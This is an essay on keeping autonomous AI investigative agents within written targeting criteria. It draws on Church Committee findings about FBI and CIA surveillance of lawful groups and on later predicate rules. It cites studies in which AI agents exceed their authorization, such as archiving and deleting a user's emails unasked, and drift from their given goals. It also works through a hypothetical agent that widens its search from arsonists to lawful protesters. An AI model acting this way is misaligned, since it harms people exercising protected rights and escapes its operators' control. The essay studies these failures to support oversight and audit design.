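# Keeping autonomous investigative agents within authorized targeting criteria

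## What investigative agents do and what authorizing a target means

An investigative agent is an AI system that searches records or online sources in many steps, choosing each next step and each next subject itself. A police force, an intelligence service or a security company sets the mission, such as finding people who are preparing attacks. The agent then works through posts, accounts and files until it has something to report. Older software helped analysts with separate parts of this work, such as collecting web pages or filtering them by keyword, but an investigative agent also chooses whom to investigate.

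The danger is that an investigation spreads from the people an agency had authority to look for to people who lawfully protest, worship, report the news or take part in politics. The US Senate's Church Committee found in the 1970s that agencies had widened their investigations in this way for decades, without AI. Anyone who runs an investigative agent therefore has to set binding written criteria for whom it may investigate, and be able to check afterwards whether it followed them.

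### How an agent arrives at its next subject

Most current investigative agents run the same loop. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies, many of them on AI in open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information). They describe an agent that plans what to collect, calls an outside tool such as a search service or a database, observes the result, revises its reasoning, and repeats until it meets the objective or reaches a stopping condition. Commercial "deep research" products work in much the same way. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientific work, describes them in five steps: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize.

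The agent uses the same loop whether or not its mission is about people. An agent that compares labour markets reads one table and then decides which table to open next. When the mission is about people, the agent is often deciding which person to look at next. For example, it may read a man's post, see that a woman has replied with approval, and then open her account. In a police department, that would be a decision to look into somebody, and an officer might have to justify it, but in the loop it is one of hundreds of tool calls and has the same form as looking up a postcode.

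Some designs make the decision even harder to find. In the standard loop, the agent sees each result before it chooses its next action. *OpenSaC* (2026), which describes a software library for research agents, treats much of this back-and-forth as waste and proposes grouping routine operations, such as merging lists of candidates or filtering passages, into programs that run without further decisions by the model. This is sensible for wage statistics, but when the candidates are people, one line in a filter determines the outcome of thousands of targeting decisions at once, and the log may contain no separate step for any of them.

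How much the agent decides depends on the mission. The instruction "Find out whether the owner of this account bought fuel cans" leaves it little to decide. "Find people preparing attacks" gives it an aim but does not name a subject. The agent will then decide whatever the operator has not, including what counts as preparing, where to look, which hints to follow up and whose account to examine next.

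Human investigators have worked under mandates nearly as open. *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, which the Justice Department issued in 2008, allow an "assessment", the FBI's lowest level of inquiry, for any authorized purpose and without particular facts about anyone. One of their examples is "proactively surfing the Internet" for sites where terrorist organizations openly recruit. But an officer can check only a limited number of websites in a day. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had an AI agent work out who was behind anonymized online profiles. The agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, and it cost $1 to $4 per profile, so an agency would save very little by leaving anyone out.

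### The substation case and the terms it needs

Suppose an agency wants to find people who are preparing arson against electricity substations. It holds 1,000,000 public accounts. Fifty of them, or one in 20,000, belong to plotters. Another 20,000, or 400 for every plotter, belong to members of a lawful movement against a new power line, who march, sign petitions and write angry posts about the grid company. The agency does not know these numbers when it begins. At $1 to $4 per person, a full inquiry into every member of the movement would cost $20,000 to $80,000.

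The agency is the *operator*, the body that sets the agent's mission and answers for it. That responsibility should involve a named person. American law offers a model in the federal rule on criminal-intelligence databases funded by certain federal grants, which the National Criminal Intelligence Resource Center (NCIRC) publishes as the *28 CFR Part 23 Regulation*. The rule requires the head of the agency, or an official with delegated authority, to certify in writing that he or she takes full responsibility for what the database holds and passes on.

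*Targeting criteria* are the written conditions a person or group must meet before the agent may collect or analyse information about them. The mission alone is not a criterion. In the substation case, a criterion might be that the account holder has announced an intention to damage a substation or has asked others to help damage one.

A *predicate* is the set of specific facts that must be on record before an investigation or search of a person may begin. Unlike the criterion, which is general, a predicate concerns one individual and might be a specific post by a specific account on a specific date. Under the federal rule, the facts must give a trained officer or investigator a basis to believe there is "a reasonable possibility" that the person or organization is involved in a definable criminal activity.

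*Protected activity* means speech, assembly, worship, journalism and political association that the law shields, in the United States chiefly under the First Amendment. The agency may still investigate someone who goes on marches if the investigation is about a criminal plot. The federal rule forbids holding information about someone's political, religious or social views unless it directly relates to criminal conduct and there is reasonable suspicion about the subject. The Attorney General's guidelines are looser. They do not authorize investigating Americans "solely for the purpose of monitoring" protected activity, so an operator who has any second purpose can avoid the restriction.

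An agent's permission to open an account matters even when anyone can read that account, because being able to do something is different from being authorized to do it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. While making the list, the agent archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing of value, but the agent has still overstepped, because she never asked it to do this. The paper attributes the problem to agents getting their authority through natural language, which is ambiguous, whereas ordinary software has exact access rules. In the paper's tests, agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs.

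The same holds for the substation agent. If it opens 300 protesters' accounts, finds nothing and reports nothing, it has still investigated 300 people without authority, even though nobody has suffered any visible injury. An evaluation based only on the agent's final report would give it a perfect score.

A *specification* states the targeting criteria and limits in a form that software can check and people can review. Zhang and colleagues built something similar for their tests, a three-part "authorization contract" that contains the instruction, the conditions for counting the task as complete, and a list of actions that fall outside it. An *audit* checks the agent's decisions against the criteria in force at the time. An audit of the substation agent has to cover the accounts it opened and dropped as well as the names it reported.

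### Three routes from the plotters to the protesters

*Target drift* occurs when the set of people investigated grows beyond what the targeting criteria authorize. This can happen when a criterion is read more loosely, when people are added because they are associated with existing targets, or when new categories are added.

An agent can read a criterion more loosely without changing its text. It starts with people who have announced that they will damage a substation, then accepts "someone should pull the plug on this thing", and later "we will stop this line whatever it takes". Many of the 20,000 protesters write like that. If the agent misreads only 1 percent of them, it lists 200 protesters alongside at most 50 plotters.

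There is experimental evidence that models bring their own idea of a category to labeling tasks. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine language models to label posts as toxic, hateful or offensive under definitions that differed between datasets. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their plain-language account of the work, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, since it targets no protected group. When a model's first answer was wrong, adding the definition or some examples corrected it only 34.8 percent of the time. The figure fell to about 21 percent when the model had reported more than 90 percent confidence in its mistake.

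The models did respond to wording. Broad definitions made them flag too much, by 9 to 13 percentage points, and narrow ones made them flag too little, by 7 to 12. Their average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent whichever definition they had, so confidence scores would not have revealed these errors. The experiment used toxicity labels, not threats, and the models, which included GPT-4o-mini and several Llamas, are well behind those of late 2026. It supports only the modest conclusion that putting a definition in the instructions does not guarantee that the model applies it.

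An agent that looks for targets by association moves from one person to that person's contacts. One of the plotters follows the movement's announcement account, as anybody angry about the power line might. The agent opens that account, then the accounts of its other followers, and in two steps it can reach all 20,000, most of whom have never written about fire. Some designs make this easy, such as a Tsinghua University system, described by Palmieri and colleagues, that stores the entities it finds and the relationships between them in a graph database, so that every link can be followed later. An agency that forbade its agent to look at any contacts would lose real leads, since a plotter's accomplices are among them. For police databases, the Bureau of Justice Assistance (2015), a Justice Department office, advised against automatically entering the members of an organization without first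 determining that it is a criminal enterprise or front.

An agent can also add new categories of target without misreading its criteria or following a link from an existing target. Arsonists must know where substations are, so the agent might add people who publish maps of the grid. They presumably also dislike the grid company, so it might add people who campaign against grid expansion. Each addition has a reason and might pass for diligence, but the second makes the whole movement a target. This can happen when an agent starts mapping opposition to the power line to find plotters and comes to treat the mapping as its goal. Researchers call this general phenomenon "goal drift", which *Technical Report* (2025) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. More recent agents resist it better, but according to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they often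 adopt drift already present in work they take over from a weaker agent. This is a concern for agents that inherit old case files.

Haslam's psychological theory of "concept creep", summarized in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, describes two similar movements in human concepts. A concept creeps vertically when it takes in milder cases and horizontally when it takes in new kinds of case. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, but it now also covers unintentional acts and the conduct of adults at work. Looser reading resembles vertical creep, and new categories resemble horizontal creep.

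The rarity of real plotters may add to the pressure. People tend to stretch a category when its true members become scarce, even when told not to, and plotters are very scarce among a million accounts. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reports that a standard model of sequential learning did the opposite and leaned towards the category that had become more common. The human finding is therefore better taken as a warning about the officials who review an agent's proposals all day and almost never see a real plotter.

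### Why lawful protest attracts the search

Members of a movement want to be seen, so they post under their own names, announce where they will meet and invite strangers to join, while arsonists have every reason to keep quiet. An agent that searches public accounts would therefore find far more material from the movement even if its members didn't outnumber the arsonists 400 to one. Both groups also write about substations, dates, routes and stopping the line, and angry people exaggerate, which makes the groups harder to tell apart.

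Human analysts have trouble telling threats from lawful activity, so they miss some threats and target some lawful activity. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General (2022) examined the department's intelligence office after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The intelligence office had identified specific threats beforehand but issued no intelligence product about them until January 8. One employee had drafted a warning the day before the attack, but CBS News reported that a colleague who reviewed the draft concluded that it fell short of the reporting threshold because it "contained hyperbolic information". In 2020, the same office had made the opposite error by targeting journalists who covered the George Floyd protests, which caused a public backlash. The Intercept (2022) noted that the inspector general named this backlash as one reason for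 the later inaction. The other was a rushed hiring drive in 2019 that had brought in inexperienced and untrained staff. An agency that tells its agent only to be more careful, or more alert, may replace one of these errors with the other.

### Drift by the agent and widening by the operator

An investigation can also spread because the operator orders it, not only because the agent widens it. Officials may rewrite the criteria so that opponents of the power line qualify, or may direct the agent at the movement without changing the criteria. The rules themselves allow some widening. The Attorney General's guidelines define threats to the national security by a list, from international terrorism to foreign computer intrusion, that ends with "other matters determined by the Attorney General", consistent with the governing executive order. Such an addition can be lawful, and it is clear who made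 it.

Other orders may have no lawful basis. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Project sent two US senators the *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* on behalf of Fields, a former supervisory analyst in the FBI's Los Angeles office. Fields alleges that in 2025 the Justice Department's leadership and the White House directed the FBI to investigate people protesting against immigration enforcement, solely because of their protected activity. These are one former employee's allegations. If they are right, the fault lay in the order rather than in how the Los Angeles office read its targeting criteria.

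The remedies differ accordingly. Against drift by the agent, the operator can use a tighter specification, software that will not open an account without a predicate, tests before deployment, and checkpoints where a person confirms or overrides the agent before it continues. Palmieri and colleagues favour such checkpoints but caution that the reviewers must understand the tool. In one study they cite, experienced cyber-threat analysts had a median familiarity with language models of 2 out of 5. None of these measures helps against an operator that wants the protesters investigated, because an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will carry out that order too, and faster than a field office could. Protection against the operator has to come from people it does not command, such as courts, legislators and outside auditors, and from a record it cannot alter undetected.

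In practice, it can be hard to tell an official's policy decision from a category the agent came up with. For example, an agent might propose "opponents of grid expansion" as a new category, with plausible reasons, and a tired official might click to approve it. An auditor who finds only the new criterion will take it for a policy decision. The record has to show who proposed the category, who approved it, and what the approver had read beforehand.

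## The archival record of how domestic intelligence targets widened, 1936 to 1976

American archives offer evidence on whether investigators or the officials above them widen a set of targets. In 1975 the Senate set up a select committee under Senator Frank Church to examine the country's intelligence agencies. The Church Committee obtained about 110,000 pages of documents and heard some 800 witnesses. It published its findings on domestic intelligence in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), often called Book II. Book II reports that programs with limited goals, such as preventing violence or identifying foreign spies, grew into what witnesses called "vacuum cleaners" that drew in information about lawful activity. The record ends in 1976, when the Justice Department issued written guidelines for such investigations.

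The FBI had once worked under a narrow criterion. Its predecessor took part in mass arrests of suspected radicals in 1920, and in 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone confined the bureau to "such conduct as is forbidden by the laws of the United States". Under that rule, an investigator had to be able to name an act and a law against it. But Stone had only announced the rule, Congress passed no statute to back it, and it lasted little more than a decade.

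### From foreign agents to "subversives"

According to a memorandum by the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered an investigation of the Nazi movement in the United States in 1934. The FBI made one inquiry, with particular attention to any connection with representatives of the German government. Two years later, according to Hoover, the president wanted regular intelligence on "subversive activities in the United States, particularly Fascism and Communism". The wording no longer mentioned links to a foreign government, and "particularly" left room for movements that were neither fascist nor communist. The Church Committee found that no president from Roosevelt to Kennedy defined "subversive" in the directives that authorized this work.

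By 1938 the FBI was looking for subversive infiltration in a dozen fields, including the steel and coal industries, newspapers, schools, youth groups and organized labor. In September 1939 it told its field offices to investigate people with German, Italian or Communist "sympathies". The offices had to report the names of members of German and Italian societies, even purely fraternal ones, and the FBI sought the subscription lists of foreign-language newspapers. Nobody had defined "subversive", so a field office could hardly check whether a man fit the term. It used his newspaper subscription, which it could check, as a substitute.

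This search reached groups with no evident connection to fascism or communism. The League for Fair Play, apparently founded in 1937 by two ministers and a businessman, supplied speakers to Rotary and Kiwanis clubs. The FBI's 1941 report on the League found no indications of Communist activities but still went into the permanent files.

The FBI also kept a Custodial Detention List of people whom the government might intern during a war. In July 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle ordered Hoover to abolish it. Biddle called the system for classifying people as dangerous "inherently unreliable" and saw no legal authority for the list. Hoover kept the list but renamed it the Security Index. He told field offices never to mention it in reports, or to anyone outside the FBI except military intelligence.

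The FBI tightened the standards for its Security Index in 1955, and by 1958 the index had fallen from 26,174 names to 12,870. But the FBI kept the removed names on a second list, the Communist Index, because it thought these people remained "potential threats". An auditor who saw only the Security Index would have reported that the FBI had halved its targets. The Church Committee found no indication that the FBI had told the Justice Department about the second list. In 1960 the FBI renamed it the Reserve Index and expanded it to include teachers, union organizers, writers, lawyers and doctors whom it thought likely to aid subversives in an emergency. The novelist Norman Mailer was on it, as was a professor who had merely praised the Soviet Union to a class.

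By 1960, FBI headquarters had opened about 432,000 files on individuals and groups in the "subversive" field. The FBI estimated that Communist Party membership had peaked at 80,000 in 1944. Comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates how far targeting had spread, since the files had built up over decades while members came and went. But the FBI's 1960 manual set no firm standard for how dangerous a person had to be to warrant investigation, and it required agents to investigate when in doubt, so every unclear case added a target.

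### Lawful groups and the theory of infiltration

The FBI ran its broadest collection program under the heading COMINFIL, short for "communist infiltration". Its premise was that communists joined lawful organizations in order to steer them. The intended targets were any communists in an organization, but the Church Committee concluded that the organization itself often became the target.

The longest example in Book II is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading civil rights group. According to one FBI report, the case began in 1941 with a protest by 15 black mess attendants against discrimination in the Navy. That September, the FBI's Oklahoma City office reported that the NAACP had a "strong tendency" to "steer clear of Communist activities". But the same report, which the Church Committee quotes in a footnote, also noted a strong movement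 among communists to *attempt* to dominate the group, and on that basis concluded that the FBI would watch it closely.

The FBI's investigation of the NAACP lasted at least 25 years, spread to chapters across the nation, and found nothing to contradict the 1941 report. The New York office sent headquarters a 137-page report on the organization's officers, convention, membership and stand against communism. In 1956 informants told the FBI about a civil rights delegation's plans to visit five senators, and later reports covered what happened at several of the meetings. The FBI sent all of this to the White House. As late as 1966 it was obtaining membership figures by telephoning a chapter and pretending to be interested in joining.

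William Sullivan, a former head of the FBI's Intelligence Division, told the committee how the FBI's written reports kept such cases open. He testified that the FBI wrote of communist "attempts" and "influence" but left out how far they had succeeded, because it would have had to admit that "they did not hit the target, hardly any". One of his section chiefs said instead that the FBI opened a case only when it had specific information that communists were present in a group and influencing it. Some cases in the files do not fit the section chief's account. In 1969, for example, informants reported on a public debate about missile defense at a Virginia high school, where Defense Department officials spoke. The FBI had apparently opened the case because a communist newspaper had mentioned that the meeting would take place.

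A group could also come under suspicion through an indirect association. In 1974 church and civil liberties groups held a conference on amnesty for Vietnam veterans. The conference came under suspicion because informants had reported that Vietnam Veterans Against the War might try to control it. That organization was itself under investigation only because the FBI thought it might be subject to communist or foreign influence. Neither suspicion required evidence of a crime.

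The number of people exposed grows quickly along such a chain. One informant in an antiwar group with 55 regular members and about 250 occasional supporters estimated that she gave the FBI nearly 1,000 names in 18 months. Between 60 and 70 percent were members of other lawful groups that worked with hers, such as the United Church of Christ, or people on its mailing list.

In 1956 the FBI went beyond watching domestic groups and began COINTELPRO, a set of secret programs to disrupt and discredit them, starting with the Communist Party. In March 1960 it directed field offices to prevent communist infiltration of "legitimate mass organizations", including parent-teacher associations. By 1964 the targets of its Communist Party program included a non-communist group that opposed the House Committee on Un-American Activities. The Church Committee described the targeting as spreading from party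 members to people allegedly under their influence, and then to people who took positions that communists supported.

### Labels in place of conduct

In the 1960s the FBI added targets by inventing names for kinds of people. The Church Committee found that these included "agitators", "key activists", "black nationalists" and "rabblerousers", and judged them closer to political or social labels than to standards for government action. Attorney General Robert Jackson had already warned in 1940 that there was no definition of subversive activity "such as we have for murder or larceny".

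The FBI's "rabble rouser" index grew out of a request made in the summer of 1967, when a member of a presidential commission on civil disorders asked the FBI to identify the number of "militant Negroes and Whites". The question called for a count, but the FBI made it the basis of an index of named people. From August, field offices had to investigate "racial agitators who have demonstrated a potential for fomenting racial discord". The FBI eventually defined a rabble rouser as someone who tries to stir others to violence by playing on their feelings and prejudices, "a demagogue". Evidence could show that a person had urged violence, but "demagogue" was broad enough to describe many elected politicians.

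Claims about "potential" conduct widened the FBI's targeting as much as the labels did. The FBI made Martin Luther King a target of its COINTELPRO operations against "Black Nationalist Hate Groups" on the theory that he might one day abandon nonviolence. It investigated the women's liberation movement on the theory that its activities might lead to demonstrations and violence. In 1970 it ordered investigations of every Black Student Union, whether or not the group had ever taken part in disorders. No fact about the present can disprove a claim about what somebody might do later, so these investigations had no natural end. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975) includes a hearing at which the committee's chief counsel described an FBI agent's report on the women's liberation movement. The agent concluded that the women wished to be free of "the humdrum existence of being only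 a wife and mother", and the report was followed by the instruction "Continue to investigate."

### Operation CHAOS and the search for a negative

The CIA had even less authority to investigate American protesters than the FBI did, because the 1947 law that created it denied it any internal security functions. In 1967 it nonetheless began Operation CHAOS to find out whether foreign powers were behind the protests against the Vietnam War. That year it concluded that communist front groups did not control student organizations, and in 1968 it found that the student protests were essentially homegrown. In 1971 it found no evidence that foreign governments or intelligence services controlled the radical left.

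Each of these answers led to more collection. According to the Church Committee, Presidents Johnson and Nixon did not believe the CIA and pressed it to look harder. The Nixon White House told the agency to broaden its targeting criteria and to interpret "foreign Communist support" liberally. It also suggested that the CIA's collection capabilities might be inadequate, in effect treating a report that found nothing as evidence of a gap in the search.

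The CIA assumed that it could rule out foreign involvement in a group only by knowing about "each and every one of these persons", so it targeted the whole membership. It also told its overseas stations to count any contact between a foreigner and an American opponent of the war as a "subversive connection", even a casual contact based on mutual interest. By the end of the program in 1974, the CIA's computers held some 300,000 names, and the agency had opened separate files on about 7,200 Americans.

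Agencies also shared names with each other. From 1967 to 1973 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, kept a watch list that included people and groups selected by the FBI and by CHAOS. The FBI also gave lists of activists to a secret unit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which opened files on more than 11,000 people and groups. An agency that receives another agency's list may not learn why each name is on it, and the name stays on the second list even if the first agency loses interest.

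There is less evidence that agencies rewarded investigators for volume, though they certainly collected in bulk. In 1973 the IRS set up a computer index that took in names wholesale from newspapers, with possible "future value" as the only test. The index eventually held the names of more than 465,000 Americans, including Hoover and the IRS commissioner, but it does not show that anyone was rewarded for adding them. The closest thing to a description of an incentive comes from Richard Helms, the CIA's director during most of CHAOS. He testified that when a president keeps asking how the examination is going, it is not a direct order, but the director feels obliged to "find some way to improve his performance".

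### Orders from above or drift from below

Helms's testimony also supports a rival explanation of the whole record, that targets widened because superiors asked for it and not because investigators drifted. The Church Committee leaned somewhat towards this explanation. It wrote in its summary that agencies "often" committed excesses in response to pressure from high officials and "occasionally" began improper activities themselves and concealed them.

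The explanation fits CHAOS well, since the demand came from two presidents and the CIA's analysts kept reporting that there was nothing to find. It also fits the Army, which opened files on an estimated 100,000 Americans and once sent agents to a Halloween party for schoolchildren because a "dissident" might attend. A former assistant secretary of defense testified that the Army's collection plan reflected an "all-encompassing and uninhibited demand" for information. Even in these cases, the agencies had some choice. For example, presidents asked about foreign influence, but the CIA decided that casual contacts would count.

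In the case of the Security Index, by contrast, Biddle directly ordered the FBI to narrow its targeting, and the FBI evaded the order. Nobody above the FBI asked for the rabble rouser index in the form it took. Surveillance of the NAACP continued under five presidents, and the White House received some of the resulting intelligence without stopping it, which amounts to tolerating the surveillance rather than ordering it.

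It is harder to establish who initiated the program in 1936. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) credits the executive branch, not Congress. But the account of Roosevelt's request comes from memoranda by Hoover, who stood to gain from a broad request. In one of them, Hoover wrote that he had told Roosevelt about communist plans to control three unions before Roosevelt made the request in the same conversation. The FBI had evidently been collecting such information before the president asked.

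FBI headquarters could overrule the people closest to the facts when they wanted to stop an investigation. The New York office concluded that one adviser to King was not sympathetic to the Communist Party. Headquarters conceded that there might be no evidence that he was a communist, but replied that neither was there "any substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist", and ordered the investigation to go on. Much of the widening in Book II took this form, a written instruction from headquarters to the field. That may partly reflect which records survive, since an instruction leaves a document and a field agent's loose reading of it often leaves none.

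Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide under Nixon, is the best-known witness on how targeting widens. In June 1970 Nixon told the heads of the intelligence agencies that he wanted better information on violent radicals, and Huston drew up a plan that included illegal mail opening and burglary. In September 1975 Huston testified that the risk was that investigators would start with "the kid with a bomb", go on to "the kid with a picket sign" and end with the one who had the opposing candidate's bumper sticker. His testimony is in another volume of the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975).

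The Church Committee quoted Huston's warning as a description of how agencies expand, and many of its cases do run from bombs to picket signs. But Huston was describing a general risk, after his plan had disgraced him, and he attributed it to people who were open to political considerations or would mistake them for considerations of national security. His sentence also suggests a gradual move from picketers to bumper stickers, but the White House directly requested attention to political opponents, even near the beginning of the period. In May 1940 Roosevelt's secretary sent the FBI hundreds of telegrams from citizens who opposed the president's defense policy, and suggested noting the senders' names. In 1964 President Johnson asked for checks on the staff of his election opponent, Barry Goldwater.

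Huston's plan fits neither explanation well. Nixon had asked for the review, but according to Huston, the FBI's Sullivan had already been complaining to him about restraints. Nixon approved the plan, then revoked his approval five days later because Hoover and the attorney general insisted. The committee found that the agencies had been opening mail long before they asked for permission and continued after Nixon revoked it. The plan concerned methods more than targets, so it is weak evidence of how a target list grows. But it shows agencies using a president's request to seek authority for what they were already doing.

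The cases suggest that superiors usually made vague demands, which agencies usually interpreted broadly. Agencies then tended to keep the wider set of targets after the demands had ended.

### What the archive leaves out

The committee wrote in its preface that it had studied tens of programs in depth instead of hundreds superficially, and had favored the cases most likely to yield general lessons. It warned that its reports concentrated on problem areas, and acknowledged that intelligence work had at times prevented bombings and exposed foreign spies. Between 1955 and 1975 the FBI conducted 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters" and 190,000 of "extremist matters". We can't tell from the committee's examples how many of these exceeded their limits as the NAACP case did, because the committee drew no random sample and had no comparison group of investigations that stayed within their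 limits. The General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, did sample FBI case files in the same years.

The FBI kept its approvals for burglaries under a procedure called "Do Not File" and destroyed them after a yearly inspection. When the committee asked for a list of the burglaries, the FBI had to compile one largely from agents' memories. The list came to at least 238 break-ins against fourteen domestic targets, and the FBI conceded that it was incomplete. In 1949 the FBI also forbade its agents to mention the Security Index or the Communist Index in any investigative report, so those reports would not have revealed that the indexes existed.

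Estimates of scale are too low because records were destroyed, and widening may look more common than it was because bad cases were chosen. Neither problem much weakens the evidence of how targeting widened, which often consists of the agencies' own written instructions.

### Which mechanisms could recur in software

Several of these mechanisms, including undefined terms and guilt by association, need no human motive. An investigative agent told to find "agitators" near substations would have to supply a meaning for the word, as the field offices did with "subversive". The labeling experiments by Casanova and colleagues suggest that the agent might keep using its own meaning even after being given a better one. The FBI needed informants and years to trace links from a party to a veterans' group to a conference, whereas software can follow two links in seconds.

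The problem of proving a negative would also carry over to an agent that may stop only when it has found something. Suppose the operator in the substation case asks whether plotters have infiltrated the movement against the power line. On the CIA's assumption, the agent could answer "no" only after clearing all 20,000 members one by one. A mission that allowed the answer "none found after these searches" would avoid this.

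An autonomous agent could reproduce a missing end date even more easily, since a program runs until someone stops it. This is also easy to fix, and there is a precedent. When Biddle approved a wiretap on the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce in 1941, he noted that there was no record of espionage and that the tap should end unless some evidence turned up within a month. Software could enforce such a condition without exception. Agencies also need no motive to copy names from each other's lists, and an agent that accepts such a list as input will inherit its errors.

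Other mechanisms depended on human motives. Helms wanted to satisfy a president, and Hoover guarded his territory, writing of domestic intelligence in 1939 that "we don't want to let it slip away from us". Some motives were ideological. The Church Committee's staff report *COINTELPRO* (1976) lists maintaining the existing social and political order among the purposes of the disruption programs, alongside national security and the prevention of violence. An autonomous agent has no career or territory to protect, but it could still favor volume if its operator judged it by the number of names it produced. An operator's fears and politics can also influence the agent through its mission, since software can follow an instruction to construe a criterion liberally just as a CIA station can.

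Not all the human motives pushed towards more targets, however. CIA analysts reported three times that they had found no foreign involvement, and the New York office tried to clear King's adviser. Even Hoover's jealousy was useful once. According to Huston, no one discussing the 1970 plan objected that burglary or mail opening was illegal. The FBI men on the committee did worry that Hoover would resent outsiders commenting on how he ran his bureau, and Nixon withdrew his approval partly because Hoover resisted. An agency that hands this work to software loses these restraints along with the ambitions, and has to replace the restraints.

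## The rules written afterwards: what must be shown before a person is investigated

Attorney General Edward Levi tried to restrain the FBI with written guidelines for domestic security investigations, which took effect on April 5, 1976. The guidelines tied what an agent could do about a person to what the FBI already knew about that person. They formed a *predicate rule*, a rule that states what facts an investigative step requires, who approves it and how long it may last.

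Software could follow much of such a rule by taking the facts on record, applying a test and returning a list of permitted methods. Levi's successors kept this form but made the tests easier to meet. The largest change came in 2008, when Attorney General Michael Mukasey introduced assessments, which need no predicate.

### Levi's three stages

*FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (Keller, 1977), a General Accounting Office report, reprinted Levi's guidelines for Congress. The guidelines first limited the FBI to investigating activities that involved, or would involve, a violation of federal law and the use of force or violence. The activities also had to have one of a few listed purposes, such as overthrowing a government, depriving people of their civil rights, or substantially impairing government or interstate commerce in order to influence policy. Burning a substation to stop a power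 line would probably qualify, but petitioning against the line would not, because a petition involves no violence.

A field office could open a *preliminary investigation* on its own initiative, and needed only an allegation or other information that someone might be engaged in such activities. It could check FBI files, public sources and government records, and question its existing informants. It could follow people or interview anyone else only to identify the subject. The investigation had to be limited to whether there were grounds for a full one, and any information the office gathered had to help verify or refute the allegation.

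If these methods were not enough, the head of the field office or FBI headquarters could authorize in writing a *limited investigation*, which allowed wider interviews and physical surveillance. The FBI still could not recruit new informants, place informants in groups, wiretap anyone or use "mail covers", which record the outside of a person's mail, at either stage. Both stages had to end within 90 days of the start of the preliminary investigation. Headquarters could grant up to 90 days more only if facts or information from the first period justified it. Levi thus made doubt a reason to stop investigating, reversing the FBI's 1960 manual, which had treated it as a reason to continue.

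A *full investigation* needed approval from headquarters and "specific and articulable facts giving reason to believe" that the person or group was or might be engaged in the listed activities. Headquarters had to consider how large, likely and immediate the harm was, and the danger the investigation posed to privacy and free expression. The FBI could then use mail covers, court-ordered wiretaps and new informants, whose use had to be reviewed at least every 180 days. It had to explain the case to the Justice Department within a week, report again within 90 days, and get the department's written approval to continue beyond a year.

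Suppose an anonymous caller says that a named member of the movement against the power line plans to burn a substation. Levi's rules would have let the FBI check his record and his public posts. If the FBI found nothing within 90 days, it would have closed the case without investigating the other 19,999 members.

The rules were weaker if the caller accused the whole movement, because they allowed investigations of groups without specifying when a group's members became targets too. The General Accounting Office had objected to this gap in a draft of the rules. It wanted the attorney general to determine first that a group might use violence. The FBI could then have investigated the group's leaders, but ordinary members only if it had information that they had committed violence or were likely to. Levi's final text left out this proposal.

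The guidelines also rested on the attorney general's authority alone, as Stone's rule had in 1924. Levi set up an Investigations Review Unit to monitor the FBI, but according to Keller it had no staff by November 1977. The drafters could not decide how long the FBI should keep files after closing a case, so they left the number of years blank.

### The changes of 1983 and 2002

William French Smith, President Reagan's attorney general, replaced Levi's guidelines in 1983 with a single document on ordinary crime, racketeering and domestic terrorism. The FBI could now open a full domestic security investigation when facts or circumstances "reasonably indicate" that two or more people were pursuing political or social goals through violence and federal crime. Smith dropped the limited investigation as a separate stage. He also wrote that investigations should not rest solely on protected activity,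 but that statements advocating crime could justify one unless the context showed no prospect of harm.

A March 1994 edition, listed in the Justice Department's *Frequently Requested Records*, kept this basic structure. John Ashcroft replaced that edition in May 2002, eight months after the September 11 attacks. He kept the threshold for a full investigation but moved decisions to lower-ranking officials and lengthened the time limits. The head of a field office could now open an investigation of a terrorist enterprise for a year at a time. Previously, headquarters had approved these investigations for 180 days.

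In 2002, Ashcroft also allowed agents to collect some information about people without a predicate and outside any investigation. To detect or prevent terrorism, they could search the internet and attend any event open to the public, on the same terms as other visitors. They could keep information from such a visit only if it related to potential crime or terrorism.

### Assessments without a factual predicate

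Mukasey's 2008 guidelines replaced six earlier sets, according to FBI training slides, and merged the rules for crime, national security and foreign intelligence. According to another set of FBI slides, they also reduced reporting to superiors and created assessments as a category outside predicated investigations. The FBI's *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide* turns these guidelines into working instructions.

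The Government Accountability Office's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) explains that an FBI employee now needs an authorized purpose for an assessment, such as preventing a federal crime, and a clearly defined objective. The FBI's operations guide describes the standard for assessments, "no particular factual predication", as hard to define but places it below "information or allegation", which was Levi's lowest threshold. Instead of evidence against the subject, the guide requires a rational and articulable relationship between the purpose, the information sought and the means of getting it, which is a test of the investigator's reasoning.

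For an assessment of a person or group, a supervisor confirms the purpose, checks that the case does not rest solely on protected activity or on traits such as race and religion, and decides whether it is worth the resources. The FBI may then recruit informants, conduct interviews and follow people in public. It may also seek a grand jury subpoena for the subscriber details of a telephone number or email account, but it may not use undercover operations or polygraphs. The guide sets no time limit and states only that such assessments are expected to be "relatively short", so the supervisor reviews the assessment every 30 days but can keep renewing it.

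Even before opening an assessment, FBI staff who are deciding what to do with a tip or an observation may read public information, search government records and use online services that the FBI has bought, as long as they have an authorized reason. An autonomous investigative agent would mainly use these same methods, so it could do most of its work before reaching the first stage that requires a supervisor's approval.

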